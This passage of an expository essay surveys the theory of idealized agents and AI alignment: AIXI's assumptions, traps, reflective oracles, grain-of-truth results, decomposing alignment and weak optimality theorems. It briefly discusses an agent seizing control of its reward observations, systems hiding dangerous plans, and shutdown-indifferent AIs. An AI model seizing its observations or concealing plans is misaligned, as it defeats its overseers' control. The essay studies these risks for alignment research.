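Her own proposal changes the guarantee instead. It divides the description of an environment into $P$ bits of structure, such as the rules of the game, and about $K-P$ bits of random information, such as the password. Leaving out a small correction, the new bound would be

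$$\tilde O\bigl(P^\alpha\,2^{\eta(K-P)}\,\tau^\beta\,T^\delta\bigr),$$

with another constant $\eta$. Only the random bits now carry an exponential cost. An environment with 1,000 bits of structure and a 20-bit password would have 20 in the exponent, whereas the factor $2^K$ would put 1,020 there. Kosoy hopes for a theorem of this kind but hasn't proved one.

A third obstacle remains even without traps and with the factor of $2^K$. A realistic agent can consider only hypotheses it has the resources to compute, and the true environment probably isn't among them. AIXI has the same problem when its environment contains another AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also notes.

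### Values, viewpoint and imperfect agents

A person may want fewer people to suffer from malaria, including people they will never hear about. To fit such a goal $U$ into AIXI, a theorist can try to translate it into a goal about observations:

$$U'(d)=\mathbb E[U(x)\mid d]$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world and $d$ is everything the agent observes. Suppose the agent's observations are equally compatible with a village where nobody is ill and one where 100 people are. Under the translated goal $U'$, this counts as 50 cases. A guarantee about $U'$ can then hold while 100 people are ill, because $U'$ averages over possible worlds and the original goal was about the actual one.

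*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two further objections. An efficient algorithm might need assumptions that make sense for $U$ but not for $U'$. Agents with different senses have goals about different observations, so a theorist can't say whether those goals agree.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) adds the safety concern that an agent very good at maximizing a reward defined by its observations will probably try to seize control of those observations. The paper also shows that goals about the world bring a new difficulty. Suppose the goal is to produce diamond, which the designer defines as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent models the world with quantum physics, someone still has to specify what counts as an atom in that model.

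The fourth gap is that AIXI applies Occam's razor to rules that turn its actions into observations, whereas physicists apply it to the equations for particles or fields. Equations for the colours that reach a person's retina would be far more complicated than these. In Kosoy's terms, AIXI behaves as if it had a privileged position in the universe.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried the most direct way to remove this privilege. Their *joint AIXI* uses a single Solomonoff-style prior for both its actions and its observations, as if the same rules produced both. They tested it on an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the resulting observations falls to zero, while under AIXI's usual prior it stays above a fixed positive number.

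This failure may never occur in practice. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the sequence of actions, and don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also prove that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to one lets it learn to predict any deterministic environment.

Wyeth and Hutter considered an adversary because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Once those hypotheses also have to explain the agent's own actions, the true history may not fit any of them. Dropping the assumption about the agent's viewpoint therefore meant losing realizability too, so the five assumptions are not independent.

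Kosoy's last gap matters for learning human values because humans are imperfect agents. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring any policy by its expected reward under Solomonoff's prior, which gives AIXI the highest possible score. But this approach assumes a particular kind of goal, and no useful theorem bounds how much the score depends on the choice of universal computer.

It is also difficult to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. Every policy is optimal for the contrived goal of behaving exactly like that policy. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent wants. Kosoy disagrees, and proposes a score that penalizes complicated goals. When the prior is known, it is

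$$g_0(\pi)=\sup_U\Bigl(\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U)\Bigr),$$

where the minimum covers all policies $\pi'$ that achieve the goal $U$ at least as well as $\pi$ does. Suppose $\pi$ takes 1,000 bits to describe. The contrived goal also takes about 1,000 bits, so it gives a score of about zero. If there is a 100-bit goal that no policy shorter than 900 bits achieves equally well, the score is at least 800.

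This measure isolates the fifth gap and keeps AIXI's other idealizations, including unlimited computation. A reader of Kosoy's overview pointed out that a brute-force search for the best way to achieve a goal can be a very short program, because it needs only the goal and a few lines of search code. Given enough time, the program would pursue the goal extremely well, but it might still score low because its description is hardly longer than the goal's. Kosoy replied that she expects this version to be only a toy model, and that a realistic one would take running time into account. The case breaks Mäki's rule because unlimited computation, a background assumption, has distorted the thing under study.

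### The division in *Embedded Agency*

Demski and Garrabrant start by dropping one assumption, that the agent is separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* sorts the consequences into four subproblems:

- **Decision theory:** how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is one more fact about the world.
- **Embedded world-models:** how it can model a world that is larger than itself.
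- **Robust delegation:** how it can create a more intelligent successor that still serves its goals.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how it can prevent its own parts from working against it or each other.

One of their examples isolates the decision problem almost completely. An agent can take either $5 or $10. The world is trivial, the agent wants only money, and it has no successor or troublesome subsystem. The agent runs a long search for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 if it doesn't.

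Surprisingly, this agent takes the $5. Let $\varphi$ be the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0". Suppose there is a proof of $\varphi$. The agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of $\varphi$ true. The second half is also true, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true in logic. A proof of $\varphi$ would therefore make $\varphi$ true, and the agent's formal system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves $\varphi$.

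Since everything else in the model is trivial, the fault must be in how the agent reasons about actions it won't take. Adding some uncertainty often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case.

Although this example covers only one subproblem, Demski and Garrabrant say the four are "not four separate problems" and call the features behind the division "very entangled". For example, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts, and a sufficiently large world may contain copies of the agent, making it unclear which inputs and outputs belong to it.

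Their closing summary puts the difficulties in order. We don't know how to think about a world larger than ourselves. If we did, we wouldn't know how to predict the consequences of our actions in it. If we could do that too, we wouldn't know how to think about what we want, and even if we knew that, we couldn't reliably choose actions that achieve it. Each step assumes that the earlier problems have been solved, whereas the $5 example is set up so that they don't arise. Treating a problem as solved is riskier, because the theorist relies on a solution that nobody can write down, like the "ideal goodness" in Yudkowsky's chess program.

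The four parts don't match Kosoy's five. The part on world-models, for instance, covers both having no true hypothesis and having a goal that doesn't fit one's picture of the world, which Kosoy lists as separate problems. *Embedded Agency* largely rearranges the problems in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, which has three main headings: agents that reliably pursue their goals, agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes, and the specification of good goals. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge some overlap in their list. An agent that reasoned perfectly about the consequences of what it knows would also reason well about its successors, but they treat successors separately because so much depends on them.

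Dividing a problem saves work only when the parts are nearly independent. Suppose a solution has two parts, with 100 candidates for each. A researcher can examine 200 candidates if the parts don't affect each other, but has 10,000 combinations to consider if they do. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* makes this point in terms of degrees of freedom, which add up when the parts are independent and multiply when they aren't, and stresses that the problem determines which case applies. The same post divides an AI into a model of the world, a search procedure and a process that gives the search its target, then notes that requirements on the target also affect the design of the model and the search procedure.

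### Components and kinds of situation

A theorist can also keep the agent whole and divide the class of environments $E$ that it may face. A solution for one part of $E$ must still deal with every interaction between the agent's beliefs, goals and subsystems that occurs there.

Researchers often divide alignment into two components. *Outer alignment* means finding a good objective for training, and *inner alignment* means making sure the trained system robustly pursues it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, finds these ideas helpful as intuitions but too vague to make good research problems. The boundary between them can also be arbitrary. If someone wraps a dangerous AI in a harmless program and calls the whole thing the AI, the failure is now inside that larger system, although the danger is the same.

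In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano instead restricts the situation by assuming that no small number of decisions matters much. If the system starts to behave badly, people have time to collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can matter, $k$ the delay, counted in decisions, before training catches up with new data, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The aim is to come within

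$$O\bigl(\rho k\sqrt T\bigr)$$

of the utility that an aligned system would achieve. With $\rho=1$ and $k=10$, and ignoring constants, the loss is 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it falls to 0.01 per decision. If a single decision could destroy everything of value, $\rho$ would be as large as the total value at stake and the bound would guarantee nothing.

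Christiano argues that a perfect objective would be enough to reach this aim, because the system could keep learning from the decisions it actually faces. A standard theorem supports this when the training loss is convex (roughly, when it has a single valley). Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, so Christiano relies on a heuristic argument for them. If that argument is right, the main remaining difficulty is finding a good objective. This is still a serious difficulty, since things could go wrong in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

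The low-stakes assumption describes the world in which people use the AI, so a designer can't satisfy it just by making a convenient claim about the AI. By contrast, a theorist who assumed that a trained model is "trying" to minimize its training loss would be assuming part of the solution. Christiano suspects that making that assumption would have led him to rely on rewarding models for very long-term predictions, which he considers a dead end.

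Solutions for different situations still have to be compatible. In the two-button example, each environment is easy on its own, but no policy does well in both. Dividing problems into low and high stakes works only if designers can tell which kind they face. Christiano also says he doesn't quite know how to formulate the catastrophic half.

He starts with low stakes partly because that half of the problem has a definition, and partly because he expects progress on it to help with the other half. A good objective probably requires a way to find out what a model knows, which would also help detect a system hiding a dangerous plan. How much this approach helps depends on how similar the cases are. If they all share the same core difficulty, a theorist may have to face it in the first case anyway. If they differ, the details of each case may allow a solution that no general theory would provide.

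## When solved subproblems do not combine

Kosoy's two-button example shows that two difficulties that are harmless separately can be ruinous together. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the agent earns one point for each round it ends in the rewarding state.

An agent choosing between two buttons loses nothing if it knows which one is good, even if the other leads to a trap. If it doesn't know, it loses at most one point, as long as mistakes are reversible.

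If the agent doesn't know which environment it is in and mistakes are permanent, its chance of surviving the first press in one environment equals its chance of falling into the trap in the other. Whatever algorithm it uses, its expected losses in the two environments therefore add up to at least 1,000 points, so at least one of them is 500 or more. An agent that tosses a coin for its first press, then sticks to the good button if it survives, loses exactly 500 points on average in each environment, so the bound cannot be raised.

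| Expected loss over 1,000 rounds | Mistakes are reversible | Mistakes are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows its environment | 0 | 0 |
| The agent doesn't know its environment | At most 1 | At least 500 in one of the two |

A theorist can drop either assumption alone, but not both. Adding the two separate losses gives a predicted total loss of at most one point. Over $T$ rounds, this prediction stays the same while the true loss is at least $T/2$, so the error grows with the length of the game.

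Each solution relies on the assumption that the other one gives up. The ignorant agent learns by making a mistake and recovering from it, so its mistakes must be reversible. The agent that faces a trap avoids it by knowing where the trap is.

### Guarantees that overlook the trap

According to Kosoy, most proofs about learning agents avoid this problem either by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes and returning the agent to its starting state after each one. If the 1,000 rounds are divided into 100 episodes of ten, an agent that presses the wrong button first loses ten points but knows the right button for the other 99 episodes.

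Another version of the second approach leaves the trap permanent and changes the definition of regret. For each episode, it compares the agent with one that behaved identically in all earlier episodes and then acts optimally in the current one. Suppose the agent falls into the trap in the first round. Its regret for the first episode is ten. In every later episode, the comparison agent also starts in the trap and earns nothing, so the regret is zero. The total regret is ten, although the agent has lost 1,000 points.

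Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret over a sufficiently general class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. That is acceptable in a game that anyone can restart, but not for an algorithm that controls a spaceship or performs surgery, unless a simulation reproduces the physical world well enough for the algorithm to make its fatal mistakes there. She proposes letting the agent ask an adviser.

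A theorist could also give up guarantees for particular environments and, as with AIXI, ask only for the best average performance under a prior, but this raises a third difficulty. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that, once an environment may contain traps, finding a policy whose average is even close to the best is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm. This holds even when the agent has only a few hypotheses, each deterministic. The known fast algorithms assume that mistakes are reversible, so limited computation and permanent mistakes are another pair of difficulties that theorists can handle separately but not together.

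### When agents model each other

Other agents are a common source of traps, because they have memories. If nobody can erase those memories, the agent can never return the world to an earlier state. For example, if a business partner refuses to deal again with anyone who has cheated once, cheating that partner is a trap in the strict sense. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that if the agent can erase memories, conventional learning theory fails in other ways.

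Other agents also threaten realizability, because each player's environment in a game includes the other players. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly, know its rules and their own payoffs, see each other's moves, and always do what is best given their beliefs. They proved in 1993 that such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The proof requires each player's prior to give some positive probability, however small, to the way the others actually play. They called this condition a *grain of truth*.

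The condition is circular. Let $\mathcal P$ be the class of strategies that each player considers possible for the others, and let $\pi^*$ be the strategy of a player who acts optimally given a prior over $\mathcal P$. The condition requires $\pi^*$ to be in $\mathcal P$, because the other players consider only strategies in $\mathcal P$. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class for which this holds.

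Small classes of strategies with a grain of truth are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting always scores higher in the current round, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Let $\pi_t$ be the strategy of cooperating until round $t$ or until the opponent defects, and defecting forever after. The class contains these strategies and $\pi_\infty$, which never defects first. A player who believes that the opponent uses a strategy from this class should cooperate until a defection seems close enough, and then defect for good. This response is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth.

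The property no longer holds if just one strategy, tit-for-tat, is added to the class. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a patient player has just defected and believes that the opponent is probably playing tit-for-tat. The player should now cooperate during one round of retaliation and again in the next round, when mutual cooperation would resume. No strategy in the enlarged class does this. The original strategies keep defecting, and tit-for-tat would answer the retaliation with another defection, so the two players would take turns defecting.

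Making the class much larger doesn't solve the problem. If it contains every strategy a computer could carry out, a player has to weigh all of them at once, which in general no computer can do, so the player's own strategy falls outside the class. Leike and colleagues observe that this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other. The class of all strategies, computable or not, is too large, because there is usually no way to define a useful prior over it.

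Realizability, the assumption that an agent's hypotheses include the true environment, is harmless when there is only one agent. It holds for an ideal agent in a computable world and for an ordinary program in a world of simpler programs. The assumption fails when the theorist adds a second agent as capable as the first.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with *reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced a year earlier. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The program $T$ may toss coins and consult the oracle, so the oracle must answer questions about programs that depend on its own answers.

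This seems to invite a contradiction, because a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. It would output 0 if the oracle said yes and 1 if the oracle said no, so either answer would be false.

A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it sometimes answers at random. Let $O(T,x,p)$ be the probability that it says yes. The definition requires only that

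$$\Pr[T(x)=1]>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1,$$

$$\Pr[T(x)=0]>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0.$$

If the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer yes with any probability. Suppose it says yes to the contrary program with probability $q$, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were less than $1/2$, a 1 would be more likely than not, and the first condition would require $q=1$. If $q$ were greater than $1/2$, the second condition would require $q=0$. The only consistent value is therefore $q=1/2$. The oracle then answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither condition is violated.

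An agent can use the same device to choose an action. Suppose that it values action $a$ at $V(a)$ and action $b$ at $V(b)$, both between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+V(a)-V(b)\bigr)$$

and asks whether this exceeds $1/2$. With values of 0.7 and 0.5 the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $a$. With equal values the probability is exactly $1/2$, and the oracle may pick at random.

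These ties matter in a game such as matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. A predictable player loses to anyone who predicts their moves, so in equilibrium both choose at random. But a player who only maximizes expected reward never needs to randomize, because they can pick the better side, or either side if both are equally good. In this game, the oracle breaks the tie at random.

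Leike and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy. It also contains the best strategy for a player whose uncertainty ranges over the whole class, because the oracle answers questions that would otherwise require a more powerful machine. The class therefore has a grain of truth.

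Earlier theorems had suggested this was impossible. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four natural conditions at once. One condition, purity, requires that for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that always picks a move the randomizing one makes with more than some fixed probability. The oracle's class violates purity. It includes a strategy that asks in round $t$ what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so each disagrees with this strategy in some round.

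Dean Foster and Peyton Young identified another obstacle. If nature adds a small random real number to each payoff, the values of two actions are almost never exactly equal. The players then don't randomize, and they can't act rationally while also predicting each other. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) reply that their setting doesn't permit arbitrary real perturbations, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. The solution thus depends on payoffs that a program can specify.

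No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell how good the current guess is. The construction in the 2016 paper lists all possible questions and looks for rough answers to the first one, then finer answers to the first two, and so on. At each stage the program can check in finite time whether the answers so far are consistent. If it can't extend them, it goes back and tries others. It has to revise any given answer only a finite number of times.

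Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It had concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know. The 2025 paper constructs the missing piece, a strategy $\zeta$ within the class that satisfies

$$\zeta\ge c_\pi\,\pi\quad\text{for every strategy }\pi\text{ in the class, with some constant }c_\pi>0.$$

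The inequality compares the probabilities that the two strategies give to any sequence of moves. A player who models each opponent as $\zeta$ gives some weight to everything the opponent might do. If all players do this and respond optimally, their play approaches an equilibrium in any computable repeated game. They don't need to know that the others reason as they do, a condition considered necessary in the earlier paper.

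### One oracle for everyone

All the players must consult the same oracle. The definition of a reflective oracle leaves some answers open, so there are many such oracles, and they can give different answers in the same situation. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. One oracle may lead both drivers to keep left, and another may lead both to keep right. Each oracle is consistent, but drivers who rely on different ones may collide.

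The problem goes beyond a first meeting. Wyeth and colleagues note that a program with access to the right reflective oracle could produce any behaviour, even an uncomputable one. But each oracle's class of strategies is only as large as the list of programs. An opponent with a different oracle may therefore follow a strategy outside the player's class, and realizability fails again.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the assumption that all agents share an oracle as the solution's main weakness, since it amounts to assuming that someone has centrally coordinated the agents' design. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It is easiest to defend when an agent predicts its own future behaviour, because an agent can reasonably use one oracle for itself and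 its environment. They use this case to fill a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns a model of its own policy and uses it in place of long-term planning. An earlier paper had assumed that the agent's true policy was among those it considered, but did not give a class of policies for which this is true.

A shared oracle also does not solve the problem of traps. Leike and colleagues show this with a game of matching pennies in which the players now don't know which game they are playing, or even that there is an opponent. Player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two rounds in three. Player 2 could win every round by showing the opposite of player 1's coin, but it has a dogmatic prior in favour of "always heads", like the prior Leike and Hutter used against AIXI. Player 1 has a similar prior. Each player acts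 optimally given its beliefs and has the truth among its hypotheses, yet they never reach an equilibrium because neither dares to experiment.

To restore convergence, Leike and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it try things that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. Agents that do this are *asymptotically optimal*, which means that

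$$\mathbb E\bigl[V^*(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)\bigr]\to 0.$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to round $t$, $V^*(h_t)$ is the most that any policy could still earn after that history, and $V^\pi(h_t)$ is what the agent will earn.

Both values start from the history that the agent has actually produced, so the guarantee doesn't protect the agent from traps. A Thompson-sampling agent that starts the two-button game with even odds picks the wrong hypothesis half the time, presses the wrong button and falls into the trap. From then on, both the agent and the best possible policy earn nothing, so the difference is zero. The other half of the time, the agent knows the right button after one press. It is therefore asymptotically optimal from the second round, even though it has lost 500 points on average. As with the modified regret for episodes, the guarantee holds because it excludes losses once they are irreversible.

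The cautious agent avoids traps but may never learn. The bold agent does learn, but it may be in a trap by then. The oracle provides realizability, which helps with neither problem.

### Whether alignment can be divided

These examples bear on whether researchers can divide alignment into parts, solve them separately and combine the solutions. John Wentworth argued in *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress* (February 2025) that a solution to one part of a problem is useful only if it still works when others solve the rest differently. Trying every button fails this test because it works if someone else can make mistakes reversible but is dangerous under any other solution to the problem of traps. A method for predicting which buttons are harmful would be useful whether or not mistakes can be reversed.

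*Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a forum post, considers a plan that succeeds only if researchers solve problems A, B and C. If C looks hardest, they shouldn't spend years on A just because it is pleasant and tractable, since that work is wasted if C has no solution. Leaving B aside, suppose that A will take three years and is certain to succeed, while C will take one year and has one chance in five. Starting with A always takes four years, while starting with C takes $1+0.2\times3=1.6$ years on average and has the same chance of success.

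One commenter answered that solving easy parts builds the tools and intuition for the hard ones. Another thought that solutions to A and B usually have some value without C, and may make C unnecessary. The post's author replied that this is true of a business, which can earn money with half its problems unsolved, but that a partly aligned AI could still kill everyone. A third commenter accepted the advice provided that the problems are separable. They aren't separable in the two-button game, where planning around a known trap is trivial and so is learning which of two reversible buttons is better. A researcher who looked for the hardest part would not find one, because all the difficulty comes from combining the two.

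The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, formed in Prague around Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, expects such interactions to be common. Its 2022 announcement describes a separate alignment problem at every boundary between systems with different goals, such as a developer and an AI, or AI companies and governments. Researchers usually study one boundary and assume that the others are nearly independent. The group thinks there is a substantial chance that the boundaries interact strongly. For example, an AI that was good at modelling and persuading people would affect politics even if its developers had aligned it for a narrow task.

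Another of the group's examples, closer to the theory of ideal agents, concerns the common assumption that the person an AI serves has consistent preferences. The group replaces this person with one who has several parts, each wanting something different, and a rule such as voting that combines them. "Aligned with this person" can then mean several incompatible things. Under some of those meanings, an apparently successful AI would have a reason to make the person more consistent, and the group thinks this pressure could be dangerous. Applying a solution designed for consistent people to real people would therefore create a new problem.

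In a comment on the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that aligning one AI with its developers is hugely more difficult and more lethal than the problem at any other boundary. He also thought that it requires skills almost unrelated to those needed for politics or for security at AI companies, and that people turn to the easier problems because nobody knows how to make progress on the central one. A defender of the group traced the disagreement to the pace of change, arguing that if AI systems improve gradually, no single system will be stronger than the rest of the world combined, and politics will have changed greatly before the most dangerous systems exist. Another commenter pointed out that this reply combines several assumptions, such as slow progress and the existence of models that are safe yet capable enough to help with alignment, and that some could be true without the others.

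Yudkowsky's objection is mainly about difficulty and skills, while the group's claim is about whether solutions fit together, so both could be right. For example, designing a bridge and surveying the riverbed require different training, but the bridge may still fall if it was designed for rock and the riverbed is sand.

Stuart Armstrong goes further and holds that nobody can divide alignment into simpler problems without first solving *value generalisation*, the problem of extending human values to situations for which people have not yet defined them. His *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) sets out a research plan built on this view. Armstrong worked for years on methods that seemed to isolate a part of alignment, and found that they worked only within narrow limits. One method makes an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. Such an AI won't resist being switched off,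 but it has no reason to maintain the switch or to build one into any machine it creates. To make it do those things, a designer has to convey what the switch is for, and Armstrong thinks this already requires the AI to generalize human values.

Armstrong's examples show that several apparently separate parts depend on the same information, but not that the parts are inseparable. A capable AI will probably know a great deal about human values anyway. If each part needs only a little of this knowledge, researchers could still treat that knowledge as a shared component and divide the rest of the problem. Armstrong's argument is strongest where the required judgment is itself the hard part, as in deciding which side effects count as dangerous.

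Nate Soares argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a research programme doesn't help much. Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that her own programme contains a variety of well-prepared problems that "can be attacked in parallel". But she also calls both traps and nonrealizability "especially acute" when there are several agents, and holds that designers must understand every fundamental aspect of agency that their AI has, because they are likely to miss the target if they don't. The programme therefore needs all of its parts, and at least some of them interact.

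These positions are compatible if researchers divide up the search for results without expecting every result to combine with the others. Impossibility results do carry over, because if no policy meets a requirement in every environment of a class $E$, none meets it in every environment of a larger class containing $E$. Kosoy assumed there were no traps when studying the password game, but the game rules out the same regret bounds when traps are allowed. A researcher can prove such a result without knowing what colleagues are doing, and all of them can rely on it.

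An algorithm that works throughout $E$ may fail on a larger class, so someone has to check the proof again each time a theorist enlarges the class. With five simplifying assumptions, there are five ways to drop one, ten ways to drop two, and 31 ways to drop at least one. Solving the five cases that each drop a single assumption leaves the other 26 open, though few of those may matter, and a single algorithm that works without any of the assumptions would cover all 31.

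## Trivial and nontrivial theorems: must a capable agent have a model of its world?

Extending a theorem to a larger class of environments is worth the effort only if the theorem had some content in the smaller one. A proof can be correct and still tell theorists nothing about agents. Three questions help them recognize such a proof:

1. Do the assumptions already contain the conclusion? One of Demski and colleagues' short proofs about tiling agents had this fault.
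2. Does some uninteresting case satisfy the conclusion? If a rock meets the definition of an optimal agent, it is no achievement for AIXI to meet it too.
3. Does the conclusion survive without a key assumption? If so, the theorem may be stronger than its author thought, but it is no evidence that the assumption matters.

For a nontrivial theorem, the answer to all three is no.

### When every policy is optimal

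The statement "every agent maximizes some utility function" is true but nearly uninformative, because any policy is optimal for the contrived goal of following that policy. For example, a rock counts as a perfect agent whose goal is to lie still. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that the policy is optimal for such a goal under any prior, so the statement doesn't restrict the agent's beliefs either. Kosoy's penalty on complicated goals is one way to make the statement informative.

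The theory of AIXI contained a less obvious case. A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy earns at least as much in every environment of the class and more in at least one. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that AIXI's way of choosing actions is Pareto optimal. AIXI maximizes a weighted average of its reward over all the environments, and every environment has a positive weight. A policy that was never worse and sometimes better would therefore have a higher average than AIXI's, which is already the maximum. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary for any agent that aims to be optimal.

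Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy meets this condition in AIXI's setting. Take any policy $\pi$ and a rival that gets more reward than $\pi$ in some environment. The two must take different actions after some shared history. Another environment can reproduce that history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate $\pi$. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because specifying it takes only a finite history and one action. AIXI's class includes every computable environment, so it includes one like this for every such rival.

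The two-button example shows why the class of environments matters. An agent that presses $a$, sees that it has survived, and then presses $b$ anyway is behaving stupidly, and it isn't Pareto optimal if the class contains only the two environments from that example. Always pressing $a$ earns more when $a$ is the safe button and the same when it isn't. But the class of all computable environments also includes one that pays 1 forever for pressing $a$ and then $b$, and nothing for pressing $a$ twice, so always pressing $a$ does worse there. Leike and Hutter add that such environments need only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is trivial in many smaller classes too.

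AIXI also earns the highest average reward under its own prior, which most policies do not, but this distinction depends on the choice of prior. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that puts 99.9% of its weight on an environment where the first action leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 forever. Every policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. The prior is still formally acceptable because it gives every computable environment some weight. Under another prior, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

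One notion of optimality in their survey is both nontrivial and achievable. *Weak asymptotic optimality* requires the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward to vanish over time in every computable environment. AIXI doesn't satisfy it, but an agent that explores more does. However, an agent can also satisfy it by walking into a trap, as Thompson sampling can, so even a nontrivial theorem can guarantee the wrong thing.

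### Coherence theorems as evidence

A coherence theorem shows that anyone whose preferences follow certain seemingly sensible rules acts as if maximizing expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's rules concern choices between lotteries. One rule is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Leonard Savage's version derives the person's probabilities as well as their utilities. Critics often dispute one of the rules and conclude that the theorem fails to justify expected utility.

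Kosoy thinks these objections miss the point. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she describes a coherence theorem as "a piece of evidence, not a completely watertight proof". A few natural assumptions lead to a fairly narrow mathematical object, which should increase confidence that the object is a useful model. She doubts that a watertight proof could exist even if expected utility were the right framework. Her method is to start with plausible assumptions, build a theory, and see whether it is rich, explanatory, connected to other fields and useful in practice. Each success is evidence for the assumptions, and researchers can probably learn something from a failure too.

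This argument works only if the conclusion is narrow. If the rules allowed every possible set of preferences, deriving expected utility from them would support nothing. But they do exclude some sets, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates the rules whatever utilities are assigned to the three options.

The claim that an agent has a world model can lose much of its content when an observer sees only what the agent does and is free to choose which utilities and beliefs to attribute to it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that an observer may be able to assign a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random. Such an agent need not have learned anything about its world. A theorem that a capable agent must have a world model therefore has to establish more than that the agent behaves as if it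 had one.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970). They wanted to show that anyone designing a complex regulator, such as a system for controlling air traffic, has to build a model of what it regulates. They also hoped the theorem would tell neuroscientists what the brain must do.

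In their setup, a system is in some state $s$, the regulator takes an action $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z=\psi(r,s)$. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by entropy,

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always gives the same response to the same state, so that $r=h(s)$ for some function $h$.

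The proof begins with a regulator that, in one state, sometimes produces outcome $z_1$ and sometimes $z_2$. Shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so an optimal regulator never mixes outcomes within a state. It might still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, but the simplest regulator doesn't, because this randomness adds unnecessary complexity.

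Conant and Ashby call the regulator a "model" because its actions are a function $h$ of the system's states. This is a very weak sense of the word, since $h$ can be any function, including a constant one. For example, a closed valve keeps the flow in a pipe at zero whatever the pressure behind it. The outcome never varies, so the valve is an optimal regulator and counts as a model of whatever causes the pressure to change. The entropy criterion also measures only how constant the outcome is, not how good it is, so a thermostat that keeps a room at exactly 60°C is optimal.

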